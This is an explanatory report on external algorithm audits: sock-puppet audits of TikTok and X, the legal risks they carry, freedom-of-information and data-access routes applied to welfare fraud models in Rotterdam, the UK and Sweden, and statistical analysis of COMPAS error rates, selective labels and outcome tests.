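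The researchers used training videos from Democratic and Republican channels that they had matched on followers and likes, but eight of the 12 Democratic channels belonged to officeholders, while the Republican ones were more often independent creators. TikTok's recommendations may therefore partly reflect the type of creator as well as party. The researchers could also classify only the 26% of recommendations that came with an English transcript.

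### Behaviour that real users would not show

Using a language model to run sock-puppet accounts doesn't guarantee that they behave like people. On X, the agents liked about 6% of posts and opened the replies to 57%, though few people can read the replies to that many. They were instructed to react to at least one post in five, and they handled each post with no memory of the previous one.

This bias matters more for the comparison of feeds than for the comparisons of age, gender and location, where it cancels out because accounts in all four groups had the same habits. If GPT-4o, playing a progressive, often opened the replies under posts that would anger a progressive, X may have treated that as interest and shown it more such posts. That could explain some of the extra toxic content that left-leaning personas saw. Morosini and colleagues accept that GPT-4o's habits may have affected the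 size of the amplification.

Scripted accounts can behave differently from real users. On TikTok, they watched the videos they were served, but a study of real watch histories, cited by Mosnar and colleagues, found that people don't finish most videos.

The platform may also fail to register what an account does. Mosnar and colleagues used European data-protection law to request TikTok's records of their own accounts. The watch histories matched almost exactly, but the likes and follows were missing for most accounts. The same thing happened to genuine accounts used only through TikTok's website. A study run through the website could conclude that likes have little influence only because TikTok never recorded them.

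### Detection and interference between accounts

Platforms try to remove automated accounts, and their detection software cannot easily distinguish an audit from a propaganda campaign. Ibrahim and colleagues attempted 567 runs and could not use 43% of them, partly because of connection failures. In *Auditing TikTok's Algorithm During the Most Consequential Election of Our Lives*, the team describes losing weeks of data from Texas because nobody was available to fix the phones. The study ended on November 11, 2024, when TikTok stepped up its bot detection.

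Mosnar and colleagues lost five accounts during their audit and 15 more afterwards, and fast bans prevented them from running it in Italy. They suspect a faulty proxy service, which sometimes routed traffic through a country other than the one it advertised.

Random bans make an audit less precise, but bans that fall more heavily on one group can also bias it. Morosini and colleagues therefore checked whether accounts in the four groups stayed active for different lengths of time, and found no significant difference. The problem is harder when a platform suspects an account is fake and quietly changes its feed without banning it.

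Accounts can also influence one another, because many recommenders suggest what similar users liked. If X treated copies of a persona as similar users, an account posing as a 60-year-old could receive posts that its 25-year-old copy had liked. The two age groups would then look more alike, and the audit would understate the effect of age. Using fewer copies would reduce this problem but increase sampling error.

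The X study tested for a related problem, in which activity on one of an account's feeds affects the other. The extra polarising content in the algorithmic feed was 48% on the first day, averaged 33% over the first week, and then held steady. Morosini and colleagues interpret the levelling-off as a sign that activity on one feed had little effect on the other. An effect that was complete within a week would produce the same pattern, although it would probably make the feeds more similar and the reported differences too small.

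### Results that expire

Mosnar and colleagues spent about nine person-months repeating earlier TikTok audits, including a 2022 study by Boeker and Urman, which found that following a creator influenced recommendations most. In early 2025, watching a video for longer had the strongest influence, though some of this change in ranking may be an artefact of the missing likes and follows. The similarity between feeds of identically behaving accounts had also fallen, from 35% to about 10%.

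A newer audit also had the opposite result from the 2024 election study. For *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok*, Pecher, Tuna and colleagues (2026) ran 68 accounts guided by a language model, most in September 2025 and the rest in January 2026. TikTok banned none of them. On US politics, the accounts' feeds drifted towards videos opposed to right-wing politics, and the researchers suggest that events in the country may explain this.

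The two studies used different methods, so the reversal doesn't prove that TikTok changed its algorithm. Ibrahim and colleagues used phones and had their accounts watch videos passively, while Pecher and colleagues used the website and had theirs like and bookmark videos. Still, citing the 2024 result as a description of TikTok today would be a mistake. Researchers need to keep running the same audit to distinguish changes in the platform from changes in the method.

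### How many people have the same experience

A sock-puppet audit estimates what a platform shows to a particular kind of account, but not how many real accounts are of that kind. The 14 X personas were based on population statistics, but they cannot represent everyone on X. Both main studies also used new accounts, and a platform may rely more on a declared age when an account has little history.

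Ibrahim and colleagues tried to connect their results to real users by surveying 1,008 American TikTok users. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to report a rise in content from their own side. However, the sample was not representative, and people's impressions of their feeds only roughly reflect what they contain. Counting how often real users see something requires data from those users or from the platform.

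### Legal risk in the United States

Platforms' terms of service commonly forbid fake accounts, so a sock-puppet audit often breaches a contract. For years, American researchers worried that it might also be a crime. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) prohibits unauthorised access to computers, and the Justice Department had interpreted it to cover using a website in ways that violate its terms.

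Christian Sandvig, who led the paper that listed five audit designs, challenged the CFAA in 2016 with three other researchers and a media organisation. Some of them wanted to create fictitious job seekers to test employment websites for discrimination. In March 2020 a federal court ruled that merely breaking a consumer website's terms is not a crime under the CFAA. According to the ACLU of DC's *Sandvig v. Barr*, the court then dismissed the case as moot because the research was legal under the act. In 2021 the Supreme Court narrowed the CFAA in a different case, *Van Buren v. United States*, and the researchers dropped their appeal.

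The 2018 ruling in Sandvig only let part of the lawsuit proceed, and the 2020 ruling concerned one criminal statute. The latter does not bind courts outside the District of Columbia, as the law firm ZwillGen (2020) notes, and platforms can still sue researchers for breaking their terms. Researchers sometimes read too much into the outcome. Morosini and colleagues, for example, cite Sandvig as a 2018 decision that allowed researchers to violate platforms' terms.

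The most relevant ruling of 2026 concerns an AI shopping agent. Amazon sued Perplexity over a browser assistant that shopped on Amazon from users' own accounts, alleging that this violated its terms and continued after several demands to stop. In March a district court ordered Perplexity to block the assistant from Amazon, but the order never took effect, and the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, overturned it on August 4. The appeals court reasoned that the CFAA "contemplates access by a person" and that Perplexity's agent was not one, according to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2026).

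The ruling probably helps companies that supply agents more than researchers who use them. In a sock-puppet audit, the researcher opens the accounts and directs the agents, so a court could treat the researcher as the person gaining access. The ruling is also preliminary, and the court sent the case back for further proceedings (McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*).

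Fraud law is a less familiar risk. *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (Xiao, Sellars and Scheffler, 2025) explains that federal wire fraud requires a material deception, an intent to defraud and a scheme that would cost the victim money or property if it worked. Researchers who make no money may still be at risk, because the Supreme Court has treated confidential business information as property. However, one appeals court rejected a fraud claim against undercover reporters partly because their only scheme was to expose bad practices.

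Trying to avoid detection could make an audit look worse in court. Xiao and colleagues write that prosecutors accused the activist Aaron Swartz of wire fraud partly because he had disguised his mass downloads of academic articles as other traffic. The accounts on X used home internet connections and human-like pauses to avoid suspension. Prosecutors are much less likely to target an audit that harms nobody, but courts have done little to clarify when deception in research becomes fraud.

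In their 2025 analysis, Xiao and colleagues write that most of the legal concern has shifted from prosecution to lawsuits by platforms. Platforms have also threatened to suspend researchers' personal accounts. A threat alone can stop a study, because a university may press its researchers to drop the work before it becomes a test case.

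## Obtaining records of what a system did

Outsiders can obtain records of a system's real decisions in four main ways without relying on the operator's goodwill.

| Route | Who may ask | What it covers | Usual obstacles | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom-of-information request | Usually anyone | Records held by public bodies | Crime prevention, privacy, trade secrets, cost | 20 working days in UK law; years with appeals |
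| Personal-data request | The person the data describe | That person's own data, at a public body or a company | Other people's rights, trade secrets | One month in EU law, or three for complex requests |
| Data donation | Anyone who can recruit users | Whatever the volunteers can see or export | Pressure from the platform | As long as recruitment takes |
| Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act | Researchers approved by a regulator | Non-public data from very large platforms | Failed vetting, security, trade secrets | About 80 working days for the regulator's decision |

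### Freedom-of-information requests

Freedom-of-information laws let people ask public bodies for recorded information, usually without giving a reason. Records about an algorithm can include source code, a list of input variables, internal evaluations or individual case records. Zaccour and colleagues note that the newsroom ProPublica used a public records request to get the data for its 2016 study of COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending. Other researchers obtained records of a US immigration agency's risk algorithm through court orders.

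Agencies that look for fraud often refuse requests for records because disclosure would help people evade detection. Requests can also fail because of cost. In a 2026 case about how the UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) decided when to move people onto a new benefit, a tribunal found that the department held more information than it had admitted, but that complying with the request would exceed the legal cost limit (Solicitors Journal, *Lotz v Information Commissioner*, 2026).

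UK law also makes refusal more likely. The First-tier Tribunal's *Jake Hurfurt v Information Commissioner & Anor* (2026) explains that a release to one requester counts as a release to the world, and that the authority can't attach conditions to it. The authority therefore can't use the act to share sensitive data with a trusted auditor in confidence.

### Rotterdam's risk model

From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used a machine-learning model to choose which welfare recipients to investigate for fraud. The model used 315 inputs, including age, gender, Dutch skills and case workers' opinions, to give each of the city's roughly 30,000 recipients a risk score. Officials investigated about 1,000 of the highest scorers in an average year.

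Lighthouse Reports (2023), an investigative newsroom that worked with WIRED, made more than 100 requests about such systems across a dozen countries. Rotterdam initially released the source code used to train its model, the list of variables, performance evaluations and a handbook for its data scientists. After about a year of negotiation, it also handed over the trained model. According to The Markup's *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms* (2023), no other city had done so.

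Rotterdam refused to release the training data, citing privacy, and sent charts of each variable instead. Reporters then found real rows of the data, without names, in the source code of the file containing the charts. The city confirmed that it had disclosed them by accident.

The model file let the reporters query the model themselves. To test the effect of Dutch skills, Lighthouse Reports ran two copies of the data through the model, one in which everyone had poor Dutch and one in which everyone had good Dutch. The model was 2.22 times as likely to flag people when they had poor Dutch. The same method could separate the effect of one trait from the effects of others that go with it. Parents were over-represented among flagged people by a factor of almost 1.7, but when the reporters changed only parenthood, the factor for parents with one child was 1.09. When the reporters changed people's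 data to describe migrant mothers, the model was more than five times as likely to flag them as when the same people were described as single Dutch men.

Rotterdam also withheld the labels showing who had broken the rules, so the reporters couldn't compare the model's accuracy between groups. They could show that women got higher scores than men, but not whether women had broken the rules more often. The training data were unrepresentative. About half the people in them had broken a rule, compared with 21% in a random sample of recipients. Only 52 were under 27, while a representative dataset of that size would have had about 880.

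Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who reviewed the model's performance, called it "essentially random guessing". The city's own evaluation found it 50% better than random selection. If random checks find a violation 21% of the time, checks chosen by the model would find one about 32% of the time, a modest improvement.

### The UK's fairness analysis

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions uses a machine-learning model to flag possible fraud in requests for advance payments of Universal Credit, a benefit for people on low incomes. An employee then decides whether to pay.

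In April 2022, Jake Hurfurt, of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, asked the UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) for its data protection impact assessments of AI used against fraud. In these documents, an organisation weighs the risks of processing people's data. DWP refused at first, then released redacted versions in February 2023 and disclosed more during a tribunal hearing in May 2024. The tribunal dismissed Hurfurt's appeal in March 2026, almost four years after the request. The delay was partly due to illness.

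The tribunal noted that two fraud cases DWP cited showed no sign that the criminals had used inside knowledge of the department's systems. But it accepted that criminals could piece together small details from different sources, and it found that most of the redacted text had nothing to do with AI or bias.

The Public Law Project, a legal charity, requested and obtained DWP's own fairness analysis from February 2024. According to Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*, the 11-page document reported statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality. DWP had blacked out the details, so readers could not tell which age groups or nationalities fared worse.

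DWP committed to publishing its bias analysis after a critical report by a parliamentary committee, as described in Public Law Project's *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems says committee*. The resulting document, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), contained the kind of figures DWP had previously redacted. In it, DWP counts a referral as correct if the employee then refuses the payment.

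| Group | Comparison group | Relative likelihood of referral | Relative likelihood that a referral was correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Reported an illness | No reported illness | 0.37 | 0.55 |

DWP published these ratios without the underlying counts, so readers can't tell how many legitimate claimants the model referred, but they can make a rough comparison between groups. Non-UK nationals were 2.27 times as likely to be referred, and their referrals were about as likely to be correct, so incorrect referrals must have been at least 2.27 times as common among their requests. For people aged 55 to 65, whose referrals were less often correct, the figure must be above 2.8. The most extreme ratio, 49, is for claimants aged 66 and over, who made up only 0.1% of the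 data.

The department did not analyse race at all, because too few of the referred claimants had answered its optional equality questions.

The IMA (2026), a statutory body that monitors the rights of EU citizens in the UK, had more access. DWP showed it classified information during a site visit, which satisfied it that the model does not use nationality or anything similar as a risk factor. This finding is compatible with the ratio of 2.27, since other inputs may be correlated with nationality. The public can't check the finding because the IMA could not publish the details.

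### Sweden's Social Insurance Agency

Sweden has one of the world's oldest freedom-of-information laws, but its Social Insurance Agency was even less forthcoming. Lighthouse Reports (2024) and the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet sent dozens of requests over three years, starting in October 2021, and went to court twice. The agency rejected nearly all the requests, arguing that disclosure would help fraudsters. As a test, the reporters asked for information the agency had already published in its annual reports, and it replied that the information was confidential.

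The reporters eventually got data from the ISF, the public body that supervises the agency. In 2018 the ISF had published a critical report on a model that flagged claims for a benefit paid to parents who stay home with a sick child. It gave the reporters the data behind that report when they requested it. The agency had refused to provide the same dataset.

The data covered 6,129 people whose claims the agency investigated in 2017, and recorded whether investigators found a mistake. The model had selected 5,082 of them, and the agency had chosen the other 1,047 at random. Lighthouse Reports calculated these approximate ratios:

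| Group | Comparison group | Relative likelihood of selection by the model | Relative likelihood of selection among people who had made no mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | Men | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| Foreign background | Swedish background | 2.5 | 2.4 |
| No university degree | University degree | 3.3 | Over 3 |
| Below-median income | Above-median income | 3.0 | Over 3 |

The reporters needed the random cases to see how often each group made mistakes when the model had not chosen whom to investigate. Women made no more mistakes than men. The ISF's data came in a separate version for each trait, so the reporters could not examine combinations such as women with a foreign background. The agency also withheld the model's code and inputs, so the cause of the disparities remained unknown.

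Another request produced a description of the agency's own fairness test. The first step compares each group's share of the people selected by the model with its share of the random sample. A group fails if the first share is at least double or at most half the second, or if the two differ by more than 30 percentage points. Lighthouse calculated that a model could pass while selecting nearly four times as many women as men. The 2017 data would have passed the full test.

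The Swedish data protection authority, IMY, opened an inspection in June 2025. Its letter to the agency, *Tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen*, cited Lighthouse's article. The agency stopped using the model that summer, and IMY closed the case in November without deciding whether the model had been lawful, according to IMY's *Beslut efter tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen* (2025). In Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends ‘discriminatory’ AI model*, the agency gave a different reason for stopping, which was to assess whether the model complied with the EU's AI Act. The reporting clearly helped trigger the inspection, but its role in the withdrawal is less certain.

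### What to ask for

A good request specifies one row per decision, with the system's score, the decision, the date, the person's group and the later outcome. Each row should also have a code in place of the person's name, so that the auditor can spot repeat cases. The group and outcome fields are often the hardest to get, as DWP's missing race data and Rotterdam's withheld labels show.

The requester also needs to know which version of the system made each decision. Rotterdam retrained its model every year, and its 2017–18 and 2020–21 versions shared only about 70% of their variables. Combining several years of data could therefore mix results from quite different models.

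A data dictionary explains what each column and code means. Rotterdam recorded recipients' languages as numbers, and the city could not explain the code 0, which many people had. Those people were over-represented in the high-risk group, but the finding is almost impossible to interpret without knowing what the code means.

The requester should also ask how the organisation chose which rows to include. DWP's analysis covered every advance request that the model scored in the year to March 2025, with one request picked at random for anyone who had made several. A file of only flagged cases would have been much less useful, because it would not show how often the model flagged each group or whom it missed. If the organisation also investigates a random sample, the file should mark those cases.

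Small files can mislead. In one of the simulations by Zaccour and colleagues, the model labelled Black and white defendants as likely reoffenders at rates that differed by 7 percentage points. The disparity appeared in the wrong direction in over 10% of samples of 1,000 people and about 25% of samples of 500.

An organisation that won't release individual rows may still release counts of correct and incorrect decisions for each group, so these are worth requesting as a fallback. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights had only such counts when it examined a childcare-benefit fraud algorithm in 2021, but its analysis still served as evidence of indirect discrimination in legal proceedings. Zaccour and colleagues found that an organisation can usually add random noise to the counts to protect privacy without making them unreliable, provided they cover more than about 5,000 people.

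### When a private company holds the records

Public bodies often buy their algorithms from private companies, which freedom-of-information laws generally don't cover. UK law does cover information that a company holds on a public body's behalf, so whether a model must be released depends largely on the contract. A city that owns its model may have to release it even if the file is on a vendor's server, while a city that only buys scores may have no right to the model.

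Rotterdam developed its system with the consultancy Accenture, but the city had the model file and could release it. The reporters could then test a claim in an Accenture white paper, quoted by the Pulitzer Center, that the technology would produce "unbiased citizen outcomes". When Amnesty International investigated Danish welfare algorithms, the vendor NNIT refused to provide more information about its contracts, citing confidentiality, according to Amnesty's account published by GIJN, a network of investigative journalists.

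A public body that has the records may still withhold them as trade secrets. UK authorities must weigh a trade-secret claim against the public interest in disclosure. In the United States, the Supreme Court's decision in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019) made the federal exemption easier to use by dropping the requirement to show that disclosure would cause substantial competitive harm.

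Some courts have found ways to protect the people affected without making trade secrets public. In 2017, a federal court in Texas allowed Houston teachers to pursue a claim that their school district had violated due process by rating them with a private company's secret software. The judge reasoned that the company could keep its secrets, but the district might have to stop using the scores to dismiss teachers. In 2025, the EU's Court of Justice considered a credit score produced by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. It ruled that a company that cites trade secrets to resist a request for personal data must show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see.

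Public bodies can also arrange access to information before they buy a system. Amsterdam has drafted standard contract terms that require suppliers to give the city enough information to explain an algorithm's decisions and to let auditors examine technical details.

### Personal-data requests and donated data

Data protection law applies to private companies directly. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, people can ask any organisation for a copy of the personal data it holds about them. They are also entitled to meaningful information about the logic behind a decision if it had serious effects and a machine made it alone. The requirement that a machine decide alone excludes many systems, and welfare agencies often stress that a human makes the final decision. However, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision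 if a lender relies heavily on it.

The reply to one person's request is a single row of data, so an auditor who wants to compare groups needs many people to make requests and share the results, which is a form of data donation. Volunteers can also share an export of their account history or install a browser extension that logs what they see. Consumer Reports counts such projects as crowdsourced audits and has recruited volunteers to study differences in insurance cost estimates.

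Data donation requires no approval from the operator, but volunteers may differ from other users, and a platform's export may be incomplete. Mosnar and colleagues, for example, received TikTok records with missing likes. The platform can also threaten the researchers. The nonprofit AlgorithmWatch used volunteers' browsers to study Instagram's algorithm, but ended the project under pressure from the platform's owner, now called Meta.

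### Platform data under Article 40

Article 40 of the Digital Services Act applies to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Researchers can ask a platform directly for publicly accessible data. Since October 2025, they have also been able to apply for non-public data, but the Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, tells them in its guidance, *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, to consider first whether public data would be enough.

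To get non-public data, researchers must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and show that they can keep the data secure. According to Coimisiún na Meán's *DSA Article 40 Data Access Frequently Asked Questions* (2025), they must also show that the data are necessary and proportionate for studying systemic risks in the EU, such as threats to elections and the spread of illegal content.

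The regulator in the country where the platform is based, which for most large platforms is Ireland, decides on the application. Researchers can also apply through their own country's regulator, which forwards the application. If the deciding regulator approves it, that regulator sends the platform a formal request. The platform then has 15 days to ask for changes, on the grounds that it doesn't have the data or that access would seriously endanger its security or confidential information. Under European Commission rules, platforms can suggest how researchers should access each kind of data, but the regulator can choose another method.

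*If at first you don't succeed* (Goanta and Iamnitchi, 2026) describes one of the first rejected data requests. The team wanted to study paid political content on TikTok around Romania's 2024 presidential election, and asked for public posts that were hard to collect and non-public data such as reported content and internal moderation guidelines. They applied through the Dutch regulator on October 28, 2025, the day the application portal opened, and the Irish regulator rejected the application on February 19, 2026.

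The application failed five of seven conditions. The team had not adequately justified the data and time periods it wanted, or shown that it could keep the data secure. Although its members worked full-time at universities, they failed to prove that they qualified as researchers because their documents were not in an official language of the deciding authority. Goanta and Iamnitchi conclude that researchers should treat an application as a legal procedure and involve their university's lawyers and security staff from the start. They also warn that confidentiality rules may prevent peer reviewers from checking results based on the most sensitive data.

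The European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026) reports that regulators had received 49 applications by May 19, 2026. The next day, Brandstätter's *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (2026) reported that no researcher had yet obtained data. Those first seven months mainly tested the regulators' vetting, so they provide little evidence of how platforms will respond to approved requests. The Commission enforces platforms' compliance and has already acted on access to public data, including in a decision that fined X.

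## Drawing conclusions from outcome data

An auditor with a file of past decisions can count a system's mistakes and see whom they affected. The file is much weaker evidence of how the system works, because the auditor did not choose the inputs and usually can't see every outcome.

### Counting errors

Suppose a court's software flags some defendants as likely to reoffend, and an auditor later learns what 100 of them did. These numbers are invented:

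| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended | 30 | 10 |
| Did not reoffend | 20 | 40 |

The base rate is the share of all the people who had the outcome the software tries to predict. Here it is 40 out of 100, or 40%.

The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of people without the outcome whom the software flagged, which is 20 out of 60, or 33%. The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of people with the outcome whom the software missed, which is 10 out of 40, or 25%.

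The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged people who had the outcome. Here it is 30 out of 50, or 60%.

The same 20 mistakes therefore affect 33% of the people who did not reoffend but make up 40% of the flags. The false positive rate matters most to a defendant who would not have reoffended, while a judge deciding what to do with a flagged defendant needs the positive predictive value.

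### COMPAS in Broward County

COMPAS is a commercial tool that scores a defendant's risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. It uses 137 questions, which defendants answer or staff fill in from criminal records. Race is not one of the questions, as ProPublica reported, but the developer, Northpointe, has not published the full calculation.

ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains how reporters tested the tool in Broward County, Florida. Through a public records request, they obtained the scores of all 18,610 people assessed there in 2013 and 2014. They kept only the 11,757 people scored before trial, because the county used COMPAS mainly to decide whom to release.

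To find out who had reoffended, the reporters downloaded about 80,000 criminal records from the county clerk's website and matched them to the scores by name and date of birth. They checked 400 random cases and found errors in 3.75%. They defined reoffending as a new arrest within two years, leaving out traffic tickets and arrests for missing court. An arrest in another county would not have appeared in the clerk's records.

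The reporters counted any score of 5 or more as a flag, because Northpointe's own guide said that supervision agencies took more interest in medium and high scores. Their main analysis covered 7,214 people, including these two groups:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Base rate | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
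| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants because, among people with no new arrest, the tool had flagged Black defendants almost twice as often as white ones. Northpointe replied that a flag meant about the same thing for both groups, since roughly 60% of flagged defendants of either race went on to reoffend. Other critics argued that the cut-off score of 5 was too low, but when the reporters counted only scores of 8 or more, the false positive rate for Black defendants was three times that for white defendants.

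### Why both sides had the numbers right

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the two findings are connected by arithmetic. Take a group of N people with base rate p. In that group, pN people reoffend, and the tool flags all of them except the share it misses. The number of true positives is therefore:

TP = pN × (1 − FNR)

The positive predictive value is TP / (TP + FP), where FP is the number of false positives. Solving for FP gives:

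FP = TP × (1 − PPV) / PPV

The false positive rate is FP divided by the (1 − p)N people who do not reoffend. N cancels, which leaves Chouldechova's identity:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Suppose a tool has a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.4 in each of two groups. The last two terms multiply to (0.4/0.6) × 0.6, or 0.4. If half of one group reoffends, p/(1 − p) is 1 and the false positive rate is 40%. If 30% of the other group reoffends, p/(1 − p) is about 0.43 and the false positive rate is 17%.

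With 1,000 people in each group, the tool wrongly flags 200 of the 500 who do not reoffend in one group and 120 of the 700 in the other. People who do not reoffend are more than twice as likely to be flagged if they belong to the group with the higher base rate, even though the flags are equally reliable in both groups.

When base rates differ between groups, an imperfect tool with equal predictive values must have unequal false positive rates, unequal false negative rates, or both. A gap in false positive rates does not show that the tool uses race. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018) found in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* that a simple model based only on age was as unfair as COMPAS by ProPublica's measure.

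The identity doesn't justify the particular gap in Broward County, though. Chouldechova calculated that the tool would have to miss about 70% of Black reoffenders, up from 28%, to bring the false positive rate for Black defendants down to the white rate while keeping predictive values equal. But a much wider range of error rates becomes possible if the predictive values can differ slightly, for instance because the court uses a different cut-off for each group. Northpointe showed that COMPAS met one reasonable standard of fairness, but not that a court should prefer that standard.

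### Problems with the COMPAS data

ProPublica's file became perhaps the most widely used dataset in research on algorithmic fairness, but contained a mistake that went unnoticed for about three years. In *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, Barenstein (2019) pointed out that the criminal records ended on April 1, 2016, so nobody scored after April 1, 2014 had a full two years of follow-up. ProPublica had dropped the people in this group who had no new arrest but kept 998 who had been rearrested.

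Removing the 998 people lowers the overall base rate from 45.1% to 36.2%. The positive predictive value falls from 63% to 55% for Black defendants and from 59% to 49% for white defendants. The false positive rates do not change, because they are calculated only from people who did not reoffend, and the false negative rates change by about a percentage point at most. ProPublica's main finding therefore still holds. The correction weakens Northpointe's defence more, because flags were less reliable than they had seemed and the racial gap in predictive value grew from about 4 points to 6. Northpointe had used the same file without noticing the error.

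A harder problem is that arrests measure offending imperfectly. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes, so some people recorded as not reoffending probably did reoffend. If police are more likely to catch offenders of one race, the base rates and error rates are all distorted, and reanalysing the same data cannot correct them. In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on risk scores in court, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) have more confidence in studies of outcomes such as missed court dates, which depend less on policing.

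ProPublica also made a claim that came closer to describing the tool's internal rule. In a model that adjusted for age, sex, criminal history and later reoffending, Black defendants were 45% more likely than white defendants to get a medium or high score. Rudin and colleagues dispute this. They found that the scores seemed to follow a curve with age, although Northpointe's documentation describes a straight line. After they subtracted their estimate of the age effect, the scores no longer clearly depended on race.

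Their criticism is slightly inaccurate, because they say ProPublica assumed a straight-line effect of age, while its published model sorted people into three age bands. But the middle band covered everyone from 25 to 45. Black defendants in US data tend to be younger than white defendants, so some of the effect of age within that band could have looked like an effect of race.

The reconstruction by Rudin and colleagues is also uncertain, because they had none of the 22 questionnaire items on work, education and drug use and, as they acknowledge, only the tool's designers could check their hypotheses. Outsiders could not establish how COMPAS produced a score, even with thousands of scores and outcomes.

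### Outcomes that nobody observed

A judge who keeps a defendant in jail never finds out whether that person would have reoffended if released. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues named this the selective labels problem in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017). The labels are the outcomes, and earlier decisions select which ones anyone can see. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points out that the problem extends well beyond criminal justice, especially to decisions that screen people in or out.

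D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes encountering a gap in outcome data while advising a company that made small loans. Repayment records existed only for borrowers whom the human loan officers had approved. Among those borrowers, D'Amour could check whether the ones the software would have rejected had repaid, and whether it would have approved any who defaulted. D'Amour could not check whether the software was right about the people the officers had turned away.

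If judges act partly on things missing from the file, such as signs of remorse or a gang tattoo, we cannot assume that detained defendants would have behaved like released defendants with the same age, charge and record. The detained group would be riskier than its records suggest if judges were good at spotting danger this way. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gives only a range of possible answers for this situation. To reach a single figure, it assumes, among other things, that the recorded traits account for whose outcomes are missing.

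The figures from the UK's DWP don't cover bad requests that the model let through. The Swedish benefit data avoided this gap because it included a random sample.

### Putting bounds on what is missing

An auditor can still calculate the lowest and highest possible error rates when some outcomes are unknown. Suppose outcomes are known for 80% of cases, and the system was wrong in 10% of those. The known errors make up 0.8 × 0.1, or 8%, of all cases. The overall error rate is therefore between 8%, if the system was right in all the remaining cases, and 28% (8% + 20%), if it was wrong in all of them.

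This range requires no assumptions about the missing cases. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) traces the approach to the economist Charles Manski's 1990 work. The range is always as wide as the share of missing outcomes, so collecting ten times as many records does not narrow it if a fifth of the outcomes are still missing.

Comparing two groups is harder. If each group is missing 20% of its outcomes, the error rates among the known cases must differ by more than 25 percentage points before the auditor can be sure which group has the higher overall rate.

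The false positive rate needs its own calculation, because detained defendants belong in the denominator only if they would not have reoffended. Suppose the tool flagged 100 of the 400 released defendants who did not reoffend, a rate of 25%. Suppose it also flagged another 200 people, and judges detained all of them. If all 200 would have reoffended, the rate is still 25%. If none would have, it is 300 out of 600, or 50%. In this case, an auditor who ignored the detained defendants would report the lowest possible rate.

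One of the two main ways to get a narrower range is to use differences between decision-makers. If a court assigns cases to judges at random and the most lenient judge releases 95% of defendants, only 5% of that judge's outcomes are missing. *The Selective Labels Problem* builds on this with a technique called contraction. The analyst starts with the people the lenient judge released and removes those the software ranks as riskiest until the release rate matches a stricter judge's. The analyst can then compare the rate at which the remaining people failed to return to court with the rate for the defendants the stricter judge released.

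The other way is to assume a limit on how much the missing cases differ from the known ones, as *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) does. In the example with 80% known outcomes, suppose the error rate in the missing cases is between half and twice the known rate of 10%. The overall rate is then between 9% and 12%. That is far more useful than 8% to 28%, but a reader who rejects the assumption has no reason to accept the narrower range.

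### When success rates mislead

Auditors often want to know whether a decision-maker held one group to a stricter standard. The economist Gary Becker proposed an outcome test, which compares how often decisions turn out well across groups. If minority borrowers repay their loans more often than white borrowers, the bank may be approving only exceptionally safe minority applicants. If police searches of Black drivers turn up contraband less often than searches of white drivers, police may be searching Black drivers on weaker suspicion.

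*The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) gives an example in which this reasoning fails. Some white drivers have a 1% chance of carrying contraband and the rest have a 75% chance. For Black drivers, the chances are 1% and 50%. Officers can tell which drivers have the higher chance, and they search anyone with at least a 10% chance. Their searches succeed 75% of the time for white drivers and 50% for Black drivers, so the outcome test suggests discrimination even though the officers applied the same threshold to everyone.

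A different standard would show up among people close to the threshold, but the success rate is an average over everyone above it, however far. This problem is called infra-marginality. Comparing the groups' search rates doesn't necessarily solve it. In another example from Simoiu and colleagues, officers search 71% of one group and 64% of the other, and find contraband in 39% and 44% of those searches, respectively. Officers could produce exactly these figures with a lower threshold for either group.

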